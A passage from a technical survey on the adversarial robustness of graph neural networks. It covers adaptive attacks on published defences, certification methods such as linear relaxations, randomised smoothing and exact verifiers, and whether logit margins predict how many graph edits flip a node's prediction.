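| Cora | 90.4% | 96.8% | 92.8% | 91.7% | 73.9% | 65.8% |
| Citeseer | 83.4% | 95.3% | 86.1% | 90.7% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| PubMed | 96.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 91.1% | 89.5% |

NMAB performs best on all three graphs when the model under test is a GCN, like its own surrogate. Nettack performs best on Cora and PubMed when the model is linear, like Nettack's surrogate, and also on the attention network, which matches neither surrogate. Some of NMAB's lead on the GCN therefore probably comes from its surrogate rather than from the noise values or the wider search.

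### Attacks aimed at the defence

A surrogate mismatch matters even more when the model has a defence, such as a filter like the one by Wu and colleagues described earlier, which removes every link between papers with no words in common. Suppose a target has a margin of 0.60, and an attack computed on an undefended GCN links it to four papers that share no words with it. The margin might fall to −0.50 on the undefended GCN, but it stays at 0.60 on the defended model because the filter deletes all four links.

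The defended model looks perfectly robust because the attack never tested its classifier on a changed graph. An attacker who knows the rule would link the target to papers on another topic that share at least one word with it. Each of these links might do less damage on an undefended GCN, but all of them would get through the filter.

An adaptive attack is computed against the defended model itself, with full knowledge of the defence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sorted 49 published defences by type and designed adaptive attacks for seven popular ones. Nearly all of the 49 had been tested only with attacks that ignored the defence. The study tuned each defence to be as robust as possible at the same clean accuracy, then compared its adaptive attacks with edits computed on an ordinary GCN.

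They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores all links, since below that accuracy discarding the graph would be better. The adaptive attacks reduced this measure by about 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under global attack, and most of the others made little difference.

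The most extreme case was SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns. Nettack's budget has little effect on this model because the simplification removes most of the edges the attack adds. Gradient-based attacks also work poorly because the gradients through the simplification step are unstable.

The adaptive attack replaces that step with an approximation:

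$$\mathrm{simplify}(A + \delta A) \;\approx\; \mathrm{simplify}(A) + \delta A \circ \mathrm{Weight}(A)$$

Here $\delta A$ contains the edits, and $\circ$ multiplies each edit by a weight that measures how well the edit fits the main patterns of the clean graph. Edits that the defence would remove get little weight, so the attack avoids them. The attack uses the approximation only to find the edits, and the final test uses the complete defence.

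The accuracy of SVD-GCN on Cora-ML fell below 24% when 2% of the edges were changed. Geisler and colleagues used PGD to compute edits on an ordinary GCN, then applied them to SVD-GCN. Changing 10% of the edges this way lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy only from 78.1% to 71.9%. The two papers train on different numbers of labels, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Knowing the defence doesn't guarantee a strong attack. The paper that introduced SVD-GCN also tested an adaptive attack, but it did much less damage. Defences also have different weak points. Links to well-connected nodes worked particularly well against SVD-GCN, while deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, perhaps because a filter can remove suspicious links but can't restore missing ones.

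A first version of these attacks took about half an hour to build for the word-based filter and three days for SVD-GCN. The researchers published their perturbed graphs so that others could run a quicker first check on new defences. A defence that fails on one of these graphs is not robust, but passing is weak evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made for it. In a comparison of global attacks on Cora-ML, the attack designed for the model was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases.

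There is still a case for testing with attacks that ignore the defence, because real attackers often won't know which defence is in use. Ngo and colleagues take this view in their 2026 benchmark and leave out attacks built to get around a particular defence. They do include a version of PR-BCD that optimises its edits directly on the defended model, and report only marginal differences from the ordinary version. A custom attack could still break these defences, since a standard attack run directly on SVD-GCN also fails until the attacker replaces the step whose gradients are unstable.

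## Proving how low the margin can fall

An attack gives only an upper limit on a node's worst-case margin, the lowest that any permitted perturbation can produce, so ruling out every successful attack takes a proof. Most methods that produce such proofs work with the logit margin, because the network computes its logits with a simple weighted sum. With $\Phi(G)$ as the set of permitted graphs and $z$ as the logits of node $v$, the worst-case margin is

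$$m^*(v) = \min_{c\neq y}\;\min_{G'\in\Phi(G)}\big(z_y(G') - z_c(G')\big)$$

In this form, one finds, for each wrong class $c$, the permitted graph that minimises the margin of class $y$ over $c$, and keeps the lowest result. A node in Cora has six wrong classes, so it needs six minimisations. If all six results are positive, this certifies that no permitted graph changes the prediction. All six must be positive because the attacker can aim for any wrong class.

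Since $M$ and $m$ always have the same sign, a certificate for one is also a certificate for the other. The graph that minimises $m$ may not be the one that minimises $M$, though.

### A node with four contributions

Suppose there are two classes, and a node's logit margin is the average of four contributions: +1 from the node itself and +2, +1 and −1 from its three neighbours. The attacker can delete links but not add them. There are only eight possible graphs, so one can check them all:

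| Deleted neighbours | Calculation | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 2 + 1 − 1) / 4 | 0.75 |
| +2 | (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 | 0.33 |
| +1 | (1 + 2 − 1) / 3 | 0.67 |
| −1 | (1 + 2 + 1) / 3 | 1.33 |
| +2 and +1 | (1 − 1) / 2 | 0 |
| +2 and −1 | (1 + 1) / 2 | 1 |
| +1 and −1 | (1 + 2) / 2 | 1.5 |
| All three | 1 / 1 | 1 |

With a budget of one deletion, the worst-case margin is 0.33, so the node has a certificate. With a budget of two, the margin is 0, a tie, so the node has no certificate. A budget of three doesn't lower the margin further, because deleting the last neighbour would raise it.

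On a real graph there are too many cases to list, so most methods compute a lower bound instead. Here, one deletion reduces the sum of the contributions from 3 to no less than 1, and there are never more than four contributions, so the average is at least 1/4. No single graph has both a sum of 1 and four contributions, so this bound is lower than the true minimum. It is still positive, which proves that no single deletion can change the node's predicted class.

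Now suppose an attacker tries only one edit, deleting the +1 neighbour, and gets a margin of 0.67. The three values are in this order:

$$\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{proved lower bound}} \;\le\; \underbrace{0.33}_{\text{true worst case}} \;\le\; \underbrace{0.67}_{\text{best known attack}}$$

A positive lower bound certifies the node, and a negative margin after an attack proves that the node is not robust. If the lower bound is zero or negative and the attack's margin is positive, the node is undecided, so a failed certificate is not evidence that a node is vulnerable. For example, a cruder bound might ignore the budget and assume that the attacker can remove every helpful neighbour. The sum and the bound are then both 0, which leaves the node undecided even though no single deletion can flip it.

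Where the gap lies matters more than how wide it is. A gap from 0.1 to 3 settles whether the node is robust because the whole gap is above zero, but a gap from −0.05 to 0.05 leaves this undecided because it includes zero.

A certificate also covers only the permitted edits. If the attacker could add a link to a node that contributes −4, the margin would be $(3-4)/5 = -0.2$, and a certificate against deletions would not rule this out.

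### Relaxing the network to a linear program

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the first certificates for GCNs. The attacker can change words but not links, with one limit on the changes to each paper and another on the total. Finding the exact minimum is hard because words are either present or absent and because the ReLU makes the margin a non-linear function of the words. The method gets around both problems as follows:

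1. Keep only the part of the graph that can affect the target, which for a two-layer GCN means papers up to two links away.
2. For each hidden value, calculate the lowest input $R$ and the highest input $S$ that the permitted word changes could give its ReLU.
3. Where $R$ and $S$ have the same sign, the ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, so it is already linear. Where the signs differ, replace the ReLU with a triangle of allowed outputs. The output $h$ for an input $x$ must then satisfy $h \ge 0$, $h \ge x$ and $h \le S(x-R)/(S-R)$.
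4. Let each word take any value between 0 and 1. The margin and all the constraints are now linear, so finding the lowest margin is a linear program.
5. Calculate a lower bound on the program's minimum. If the bound is positive for every wrong class, the node has a certificate.
6. Otherwise, make the word changes that the calculation picks out as most damaging and run the real GCN on them. A negative margin proves that the node is not robust.

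The pessimism comes from the triangle. If $R=-1$ and $S=3$, an input of 0 gives an output of 0 in the original network, but the relaxed network allows any output from 0 to 0.75. Allowing fractional words adds no pessimism, because Zügner and Günnemann prove that the linear program always has an optimal solution in which every word is fully present or absent.

Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Step 5 is fast because it uses a standard guess instead of finding the best dual solution, which takes about as much computation as running the network once per class. On Cora-ML, using the guess reduced the number of word changes the method could certify by only 0.54 on average.

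These were the results in 2019 for a budget of 12 word changes:

| Graph | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

With ordinary training, the method also found damaging changes for about a quarter of the nodes in Cora-ML and two thirds of those in Citeseer. Roughly 21% and 16% of the nodes, respectively, remained undecided. The undecided share did not exceed 30% at any budget on any of the three graphs.

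Robust training adds a penalty whenever the proved lower bound on the margin is below a chosen target, which is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for labelled nodes and $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ for unlabelled ones. The target is lower for unlabelled nodes to avoid pushing the model to be very confident in predictions that may be wrong. The targets correspond exactly to the worst-case probabilities of 90% and 60% that Zügner and Günnemann give only when there are two classes. With seven classes, a logit margin of $\ln 9$ guarantees a probability of only $9/(9+6) = 60\%$.

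Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, tighten the bounds for the same kind of attack. Separate numerical ranges for the hidden values don't capture their dependence on the same words. If two hidden values both equal a word's entry $x$, which ranges from 0 to 1, subtracting their ranges gives a range of −1 to 1, although their difference is always 0. Chen and colleagues keep the bounds as formulas in the original words, so such terms can cancel. They compute lower and upper limits on the share of robust nodes and compare methods by the gap between these limits over a range of budgets, which they call the uncertainty region.

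These shares are for local attacks, which can use a different perturbation for every node. A global attack has to use one perturbed graph for all nodes, so the certified share is a lower bound on the share of predictions that would survive a global attack with the same budget.

### Margins that are linear in PageRank

Changes to the links are harder to handle because they alter the averaging weights. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) certifies a model that averages only at the end. A neural network first computes logits $H_u$ for each node $u$ from that node's own words. The model then averages these logits over the graph with personalised PageRank weights.

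Personalised PageRank describes a random walk that starts at the target $v$. At each step the walker follows a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps back to $v$. The weight $\pi_v(u)$ is the share of time the walker spends at $u$. The margin between classes $y$ and $c$ is therefore

$$m_{yc}(v) = \sum_u \pi_v(u)\,\big(H_{uy} - H_{uc}\big)$$

This is the four-contribution example with unequal weights and contributions from all over the graph. Changing a link alters only the weights, not the contributions in brackets, and the margin is linear in the weights. The attacker therefore tries to redirect the walker towards nodes with low contributions.

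If the attacker has a separate budget at each node, the following procedure finds the exact minimum:

1. Start with any permitted set of edits.
2. For every node, calculate the total contribution a walker starting there would collect before its next jump.
3. At each node, choose the edits to its outgoing links that lower this total most, up to that node's budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the edits stop changing.

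For a given pair of classes, the same edits are best for every target, so one run per pair gives the worst-case margins of all nodes. A run with 10,000 changeable links takes a few seconds.

An overall budget makes the problem much harder, because each edit at one node leaves the attacker with one fewer to make elsewhere. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They relax it to a linear program, which gives only a lower bound on the worst-case margin, so it may not settle whether some nodes are robust.

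In their 2019 experiments, the share of nodes certified as robust was much higher when the attacker could only delete links than when it could also add them. Robust training raised this share by around 13% at the budget used for training, and slightly improved the classifier's score on clean Citeseer. They compute the margin for the predicted class, so a certified prediction can still be wrong, and they therefore also report the share of nodes that are both certified and correctly classified.

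In these experiments, a node with $d$ links has a budget of $\max(d - 11 + s,\,0)$ edits, where $s$ is the attack strength. At $s=6$, the attacker can't change the links of any node that has five or fewer, and a node with three links gets its first edit only at $s=9$. A high certified share at low strength therefore partly reflects how few nodes the attacker can edit.

The method also covers two simpler techniques that spread labels or features through the graph, but not the GCN, which applies a ReLU between its rounds of averaging.

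### Voting over noisy copies of the graph

Randomised smoothing needs less knowledge of the network because it certifies a majority vote. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) makes many noisy copies of the graph by deleting each link with probability $p_d$ and hiding all of a node's words with probability $p_a$. A GNN classifies the target on each copy, and the class with the most votes is the final prediction. The margin here is the winning class's share of the votes minus the runner-up's.

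The attacker can rewrite all the words of a few nodes. This has no effect on a copy where the noise hides those words or cuts every path from those nodes to the target. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one of the attacker's nodes still reaches the target. At worst, the winner loses a share $\Delta$ of the votes and the runner-up gains the same share, so the prediction is safe if

$$p_{\text{winner}} - p_{\text{runner-up}} > 2\Delta$$

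For example, let $p_d = 0.3$ and $p_a = 0.6$:

| Node the attacker controls | $\Delta$ | Vote margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.4 | More than 0.80 |
| A neighbour, with one path to the target | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | More than 0.56 |
| A node two links away, with one path | 0.7² × 0.4 ≈ 0.20 | More than 0.39 |

Distant attackers are easier to defend against because the noise has more chances to cut the path to the target node. If the attacker could control any one of several nodes, the certificate has to use the largest $\Delta$ among them. No vote margin can exceed 1, so a certificate is impossible once $\Delta$ reaches 0.5. If the noise only hides words, with $p_a = 0.8$, the method can certify against at most three attacker nodes, because $\Delta$ is $1-0.8^3 \approx 0.49$ for three and 0.59 for four.

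Scholten and colleagues estimate the vote shares from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Their method takes 17 seconds on Cora-ML, while an earlier smoothing method takes up to 25 minutes. The newer method works with any GNN that passes information along links, but it doesn't cover unknown changes to the links, because an added link could create a path that $\Delta$ leaves out.

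A vote margin is not comparable with $M$. If the GNN gives one class a probability of 0.40 and the next most likely class 0.35 on every copy, the vote is unanimous and the vote margin is 1, although $M$ is only 0.05. The guarantee also applies only to the voting classifier, not to the same GNN run once on the original graph.

### Verifiers that give exact answers

An exact verifier can determine whether each node is robust if it has enough time. It may need a very long time, because the problem is NP-complete even for a fixed GNN and simple edits. Researchers often use the clean margin as a substitute because it takes little compute.

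*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the network and the permitted edits as a mixed-integer program. Each changeable link has a variable that is 0 or 1, and each ReLU has one that indicates whether it is active. A solver picks a variable, tries both values, and calculates a lower bound on the margin in each case. It discards cases where the bound is positive and divides the others further.

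Tighter bounds speed up the search, and Hojny and colleagues tighten them by accounting for the budget. In their small example, ignoring the budget bounds a hidden value between −9 and 9. Including the budget narrows this to −4 to 9, and also including the links the solver has already fixed narrows it to −1 to 4.

Their node tests used a two-layer GraphSAGE, a GNN without the GCN's degree weights, on Cora and CiteSeer. The attacker could delete up to ten links, with at most five at any one node. The solver settled every node almost instantly, but it checked only one wrong class per node, the next in the numbering. A positive result on Cora leaves five other wrong classes unchecked. Added links would have made the problems too large, so they tested them only in whole-graph classification, where the graphs averaged about 18 or 33 nodes.

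*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) replaces the general-purpose solver with quick checks. Its tool, Roblight, starts by treating every deletable link as unknown. It calculates a range that each class score must stay within, whichever of these links are present, and stops if the ranges prove the prediction safe. It also runs the GNN on the possible graph closest to the original, and stops if this changes the prediction. If neither check gives an answer, Roblight picks an unknown link close to the target and repeats the process with the link kept and with it deleted.

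They tested four-layer GNNs, with deletions only, at budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10. For a GNN that adds up its neighbours' values, Roblight settled 10,826 of 10,832 cases on Cora within the five-minute limit, in 0.22 seconds on average. GNNev, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, settled 8,122. Roblight can also find the exact number of deletions needed to change each prediction:

| Deletions needed | Cora | CiteSeer |
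|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 nodes (21%) | 521 nodes (16%) |
| 2 | 349 (13%) | 206 (6%) |
| 3 | 172 (6%) | 87 (3%) |
| 4 or more | 143 (5%) | 84 (3%) |
| No set of deletions works | 1,447 (53%) | 2,388 (72%) |
| Not settled in ten minutes | 17 (1%) | 26 (1%) |

More than half the predictions hold no matter which links the attacker deletes, but this is limited evidence of robustness because many papers have few links to delete. Lu and colleagues treat links as one-way, so the average paper has only 2.0 incoming links in Cora and 1.4 in CiteSeer. The tests also exclude adding links, which Wu and colleagues found is often the stronger attack. Finally, Lu and colleagues count a tie as robust, so by their definition the node with four contributions withstands two deletions.

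### Certificates against poisoning

All the certificates so far assume fixed weights, so they cover only evasion. A proof against poisoning has to cover every model that training on a permitted graph could produce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with another vote. To certify against false labels, it divides the training labels into $k$ parts and trains a separate GNN on each. One false label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

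If 50 of 80 models vote for neural networks and 20 for genetic algorithms, the lead is 30 votes. One changed vote can reduce the lead by at most two, so 15 false labels can at worst produce a tie. Gosch and colleagues call half the lead, rounded down, the robust margin. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the robust margin here is 15 if neural networks has the lower number and 14 otherwise. Unlike a logit margin, this margin is a number of edits that the prediction withstands.

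A larger $k$ allows stronger certificates but gives each model fewer labels to train on. On Cora-ML, dividing the labels into 80 parts reduced the accuracy of the vote to nearly 40%, compared with about 79% for one GCN trained on all the labels. With 281 parts, each model has only about four labels for seven topics. Gosch and colleagues therefore add labels to each model's training set, first by spreading the known labels along the links and then by using the model's most confident predictions as labels.

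To certify against changed links, they divide the links in the same way, and each model adds links between papers that it predicts have the same topic. With these additions, accuracy on the clean graph typically returns to between 70% and 80%. They count a certificate against link attacks as useful only where certified accuracy exceeds the accuracy of a network that ignores links.

The label certificate scales to ogbn-arxiv, the graph of 169,343 papers in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. The link certificate doesn't, because predicting the extra links takes too much time and memory. Both certificates rely on linked papers tending to have the same topic.

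Certificates for different kinds of change can't simply be combined. A node that withstands 12 word changes and, separately, two deleted links may still fail if the attacker makes both kinds of change. The permitted changes are therefore the first thing to check:

| Source | Changes in the node tests | Classifier | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann | Words | GCN | Lower bound |
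| Bojchevski and Günnemann | Links | PageRank-based models | Exact with per-node budgets, lower bound with an overall budget |
| Scholten and colleagues | All the words of a few nodes | Vote over noisy copies | Lower bound, with a chosen probability |
| Hojny and colleagues | Deleted links | Two-layer GraphSAGE | Exact, for one wrong class |
| Lu and colleagues | Deleted links | Four-layer GNNs | Exact |
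| Gosch and colleagues | Training labels, links or both | Vote over separately trained GNNs | Lower bound |

### Bounds for graphs the model has not seen

A certificate applies to one prediction on one known graph. Generalisation bounds instead limit how often a trained model will fail on new examples. In Sun and Lin (2024), *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, the robust margin is the lowest margin over the graphs that an attack can produce. The bounds have this form, for a chosen threshold $\gamma > 0$:

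$$\text{share of new graphs with robust margin} \le 0 \;\;\le\;\; \text{share of training graphs with robust margin} \le \gamma \;+\; \text{penalty}$$

The penalty falls as the number of training graphs rises. It also depends on the network's depth and width, the size of its weights and the strength of the attack. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the penalty but makes more training graphs count as failures, so the bound is most useful when most training graphs keep a large margin under attack.

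Sun and Lin's result and that of the 2026 PAC-Bayesian paper on message-passing networks are both about classifying whole graphs, and both assume that the training graphs are independent. The nodes of a citation network are linked and therefore not independent, so neither result applies directly to the margins of individual nodes.

Even for whole graphs, the bound requires the robust margin of every training graph, which usually takes too much computation to find exactly. A proved lower bound on each margin is a safe substitute because it can only increase the number of graphs counted as failures. The margin after an attack is only an upper limit on the robust margin, so using it could miss some failures.

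## Whether a large margin means a node is hard to flip

The margin measures a distance in the model's output, but an attacker has to edit the graph. The smallest number of edits that changes a node's prediction is its minimum flipping budget. Researchers often treat a large margin as a sign of a large flipping budget, because computing the margin takes one run of the model, while finding the exact budget can take a long search. This inference works only if nodes with larger margins usually need more edits.

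### Two nodes with the same margin

Suppose again that there are two classes and that a node's logit margin is the average of its own and its neighbours' contributions. Two nodes both have a logit margin of 1, but one averages 2 contributions and the other averages 20. An attacker adds neighbours that each contribute −4:

| Added neighbours | Node with 2 contributions | Node with 20 contributions |
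|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.67 | 0.76 |
| 2 | −1.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | −2.00 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −2.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | −2.57 | 0 |
| 6 | −2.75 | −0.15 |

The first node flips after one edge, while the second reaches a tie after five and flips after six. Probability margins would not distinguish the nodes either, because both start at $M = 0.46$.

If a node has $n$ contributions with an average of $m$, and each new neighbour contributes $-a$, the margin after $k$ additions is

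$$\frac{nm - ka}{n + k}$$

This is negative when $k > nm/a$, so the number of edges needed to flip the node depends on the total $nm$ rather than the average $m$. A node with a larger margin can therefore be easier to flip. For example, a node with a margin of 3 from 2 contributions flips after two of these edges, while a node with a margin of 0.5 from 20 contributions flips after three.

*Local Evidence and Geometric Readout Repair in Trained GNNs* (2026) writes a node's logits as a fixed term plus a weighted sum of its neighbours' contributions, and in a GCN the weights are the entries of $\hat{A}$. Each neighbour's weight includes the factor $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v}$, where $\tilde{d}_v$ is the target's degree, so at a given margin the number of harmful links needed to flip the node grows roughly with the square root of its degree. The relation is approximate because a new link also changes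 the hidden values and the weight of the node's own contribution. Before rounding, a node with ten times the degree would need about three times as many links, compared with ten times as many under plain averaging.

Nodes with the same margin and degree can have different flipping budgets. If a node has four contributions of +1, they average 1, and no deletion can flip it. Contributions of +7, −1, −1 and −1 also average 1, but if the +7 comes from a neighbour, deleting that link leaves a margin of −1. The budget also depends on which nodes the attacker can link to. If the most harmful candidate contributed −10 instead of −4, the node with 20 contributions would flip after three additions.

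Dang and colleagues use a condition that includes both the gap between the classes and the effect of the edit. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the highest and second-highest probabilities. To a first approximation, changing the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ leaves the first class ahead of the second if

$$(p_1 - p_2) + \frac{\partial (p_1 - p_2)}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij} > 0$$

An edge that lowers the gap by 0.70 flips a node with a gap of 0.60, but one that lowers it by 0.02 does not flip a node with a gap of 0.10. Dividing the margin by the fall that the most damaging single edit causes may therefore give a better measure, and it takes little computation. For the two nodes above, this gives $1/1.67 = 0.6$ and $1/0.24 = 4.2$, which round up to one edit and five, close to the true values of one and six.

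### Evidence from citation graphs

In their proof about global attacks, Geisler and colleagues assume that the budget needed to flip a node increases with its margin. In an appendix, they relax this assumption to require only that the average budget increases. They also report some supporting evidence from a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML, where one edit was enough to flip any of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins.

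For these nodes the budget is exact, because a prediction can't flip without at least one edit. But they all need the same number of edits, so the result doesn't show the budget rising with the margin. Geisler and colleagues give no budgets for the other 77.1%. Some of those nodes may need many edits, and others with equally large margins only one. It is also unclear whether the 22.9% includes nodes that the GCN already misclassifies. The GCN in their main tests misclassified about 17% of test nodes, so existing errors could make up around three quarters of the group.

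The result supports their use of the assumption, since an attack with a small global budget may reach only the nodes with the lowest margins. It gives much weaker support for calling a particular high-margin node robust.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, come closer to testing the relationship. They estimated the flipping budget of 250 random test nodes in each of four graphs, allowing edits only to the target's own links. When they sorted the nodes by budget and split them into ten equal groups, the GCN's average confidence (the probability it gave to its predicted class) rose with the budget. Confidence is closely related to the margin, so this is some evidence that margins and budgets rise together.

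The trend is less informative than it looks, partly because group averages don't show how often a confident node is easy to flip. The paper counts a node that the GCN already misclassifies as needing no edits, and such nodes probably have lower confidence, which would produce some of the trend. The budgets also vary little on Cora, where 330 edges were enough to flip all 250 targets. At least 140 of those targets must have needed two edges or fewer, so dividing the targets into ten equal groups would put nodes with identical budgets in different groups.

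They also found a positive correlation between budget and degree, as the averaging example predicts and the lower attack success on high-degree nodes suggests. But many nodes lay well below the trend line and flipped when the number of edited links was less than half their degree.

The margin can also mislead when there are more than two classes, because it measures only the lead over the runner-up, and another class may need fewer edits to overtake the true class. Suppose the true class leads class B by 1 logit and class C by 2, so the margin is 1. If the best available links reduce the lead over B by 0.4 each and the lead over C by 1.5 each, changing the prediction to B takes three edits and changing it to C takes two.

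Zhang, Lyu and colleagues report that the runner-up often isn't the closest class. Their attack, MiBTack, therefore tries one step towards every wrong class before choosing a direction. Removing this step increased the number of edges needed:

| Graph | Classes | Edges with the step | Edges without it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 2 | 1,961 | 1,967 | 0.3% |
| PubMed | 3 | 348 | 353 | 1.4% |
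| Citeseer | 6 | 444 | 459 | 3.3% |
| Cora | 7 | 330 | 364 | 9.3% |

The saving rises with the number of classes, as expected if it comes from finding a closer class than the runner-up. Four graphs aren't enough to establish this explanation, since they also differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the near-zero saving on Polblogs, where there is only one wrong class to choose.

### Margin consistency

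Researchers have tested the inference more directly on images. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if its logit margins put inputs in the same order as their distances from the decision boundary. Let $d_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to image $x$ that alters the predicted class, and let $d_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the logit margin of that class. For every pair of images, a margin-consistent model satisfies

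$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2)$$

They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if its logit margin can be used to detect fragile predictions, meaning that for every distance $\varepsilon$ some cut-off on the margin perfectly separates the images that flip within $\varepsilon$ from those that don't. Suppose a model is not margin-consistent, so that one image is closer to the boundary than another but has the larger logit margin. For an $\varepsilon$ between their two distances, only the closer image counts as fragile, but any cut-off that flags it also flags the other.

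The logit margin fails this test on the two nodes in the averaging example. One node takes one edit to flip and the other takes six, so an attacker with a budget of three edits can flip only the first. But the two nodes have equal logit margins, so no cut-off on the margin can separate them.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. They used an attack to estimate the distance from each image to the nearest altered version that the model misclassifies. They then compared the ranking of images by distance with the ranking by margin, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The highest correlation was 0.86, at which the two rankings order about 93% of image pairs the same way if there are no ties. Two CIFAR-10 models had correlations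 of only 0.28 and 0.43, and all the others had at least 0.68.

For the two exceptions, a cut-off that caught 95% of the fragile images also flagged about 83% of the robust ones. For the other models, such a cut-off flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust images. Both exceptions were trained with methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary. One of them had the third-highest accuracy under attack of the 19 CIFAR-10 models, so even a robust model's margins can be poor indicators of which of its predictions are fragile.

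Limiting how quickly the output can change doesn't solve the problem either. If the logit margin can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $d_{\text{in}} \ge d_{\text{out}}/L$. With $L = 1$, an image with a margin of 1 could flip at a distance of 2, while an image with a margin of 0.5 flips only at a distance of 5. Both satisfy the limit, but the image with the larger margin is easier to flip.

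No published work appears to have tested margin consistency on graphs. The definition would need a small change, because the number of edits needed to flip a node is a whole number. Taken literally, the definition would require all nodes that need one edit to have exactly the same logit margin. It makes more sense to require only that a node with a larger margin never needs fewer edits.

The image results are also a poor guide to what such a test would find. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when the network's internal representation stretches distances near the boundary by about the same factor for every image. A GNN that averages over neighbours is unlikely to do this, because one new link usually changes a node's representation much more if the node has two neighbours than if it has twenty. For deletions, the margins could be compared directly with the exact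 counts that Lu and colleagues computed for Cora. Doing this both for all nodes together and among nodes of equal degree would show how much of any mismatch is due to degree.

### When an edit changes the right answer

Even with an exact flipping budget, we assume that the original label stays correct after the graph is edited. This assumption is often false on the artificial graphs in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. The paper compares a GNN with a reference classifier, which gives a node's most probable class after each edit. An edit counts as adversarial only if it changes the GNN's prediction but not the reference classifier's. The GNN is over-robust if it keeps its prediction when the reference classifier's changes. Both definitions require the two classifiers to agree on the clean graph.

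Each artificial graph has two classes and 1,000 nodes, and a link joins two nodes with probability $p = 0.63\%$ if they share a class and $q = 0.15\%$ if they do not. A node therefore has on average about three links to its own class and fewer than one to the other, similar to Cora. Each node also has 21 numerical features drawn from a normal distribution around its class's average, and a parameter $K$ sets how far apart the two averages are. For each $K$, the researchers sampled ten graphs and tested 1,000 new nodes on each, one at a time.

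They linked each new node to members of the other class and checked whether its most probable class changed:

| $K$ | Best accuracy without links | Changed by 1 edit | By 2 edits | By 3 edits | By degree + 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 53.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

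At $K = 1$, the common budget of a node's degree plus two is enough to change the correct class of almost every node. The problem is much smaller when the features nearly determine the class, so its size on a real citation graph depends on how well the papers' words predict their class.

On these graphs, the logit margin of the ideal classifier does measure the flipping budget. The ideal classifier adds up the evidence from links instead of averaging it, so each new link to the other class lowers its logit margin by the same amount at any degree:

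$$\ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)} \approx 1.44$$

Flipping a node with a logit margin of 5 therefore takes four such links, whether the node has two neighbours or twenty. The mismatch in the averaging example comes from how a GNN combines its evidence, and not every classifier has to have it.

To measure over-robustness, the researchers count the edits a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree and average over nodes. They then calculate the share of this robustness that lies beyond the point where the right answer changes. For example, if the third edit changes the most probable class but the model keeps the old label through the fourth, two of the four edits count as over-robustness.

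For a GCN at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the degree, the share was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack. This attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. Under Nettack, the share fell to 11.4%. A GCN that also used the known labels of a node's neighbours had a share of 20.9% under the weak attack, with no loss of accuracy.

These results affect absolute claims about robustness more than comparisons between models. Under strong attacks, models ranked in the same order with or without a correction for changes in the nodes' correct labels. Under weak attacks, the correction could change the order considerably.

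The researchers could not measure over-robustness on real graphs, which have no reference classifier, but they looked for signs of it on Cora-ML. Under a similar weak attack, a GCN's predictions for papers with a single link typically withstood more than ten added links to papers on one other topic. The researchers suspect that the most resistant quarter of predictions are over-robust. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues needed only about 1.3 edges per target to flip a prediction on Cora, so a GCN's prediction can apparently withstand many links added by a weak attack and still flip after one or two well-chosen ones.

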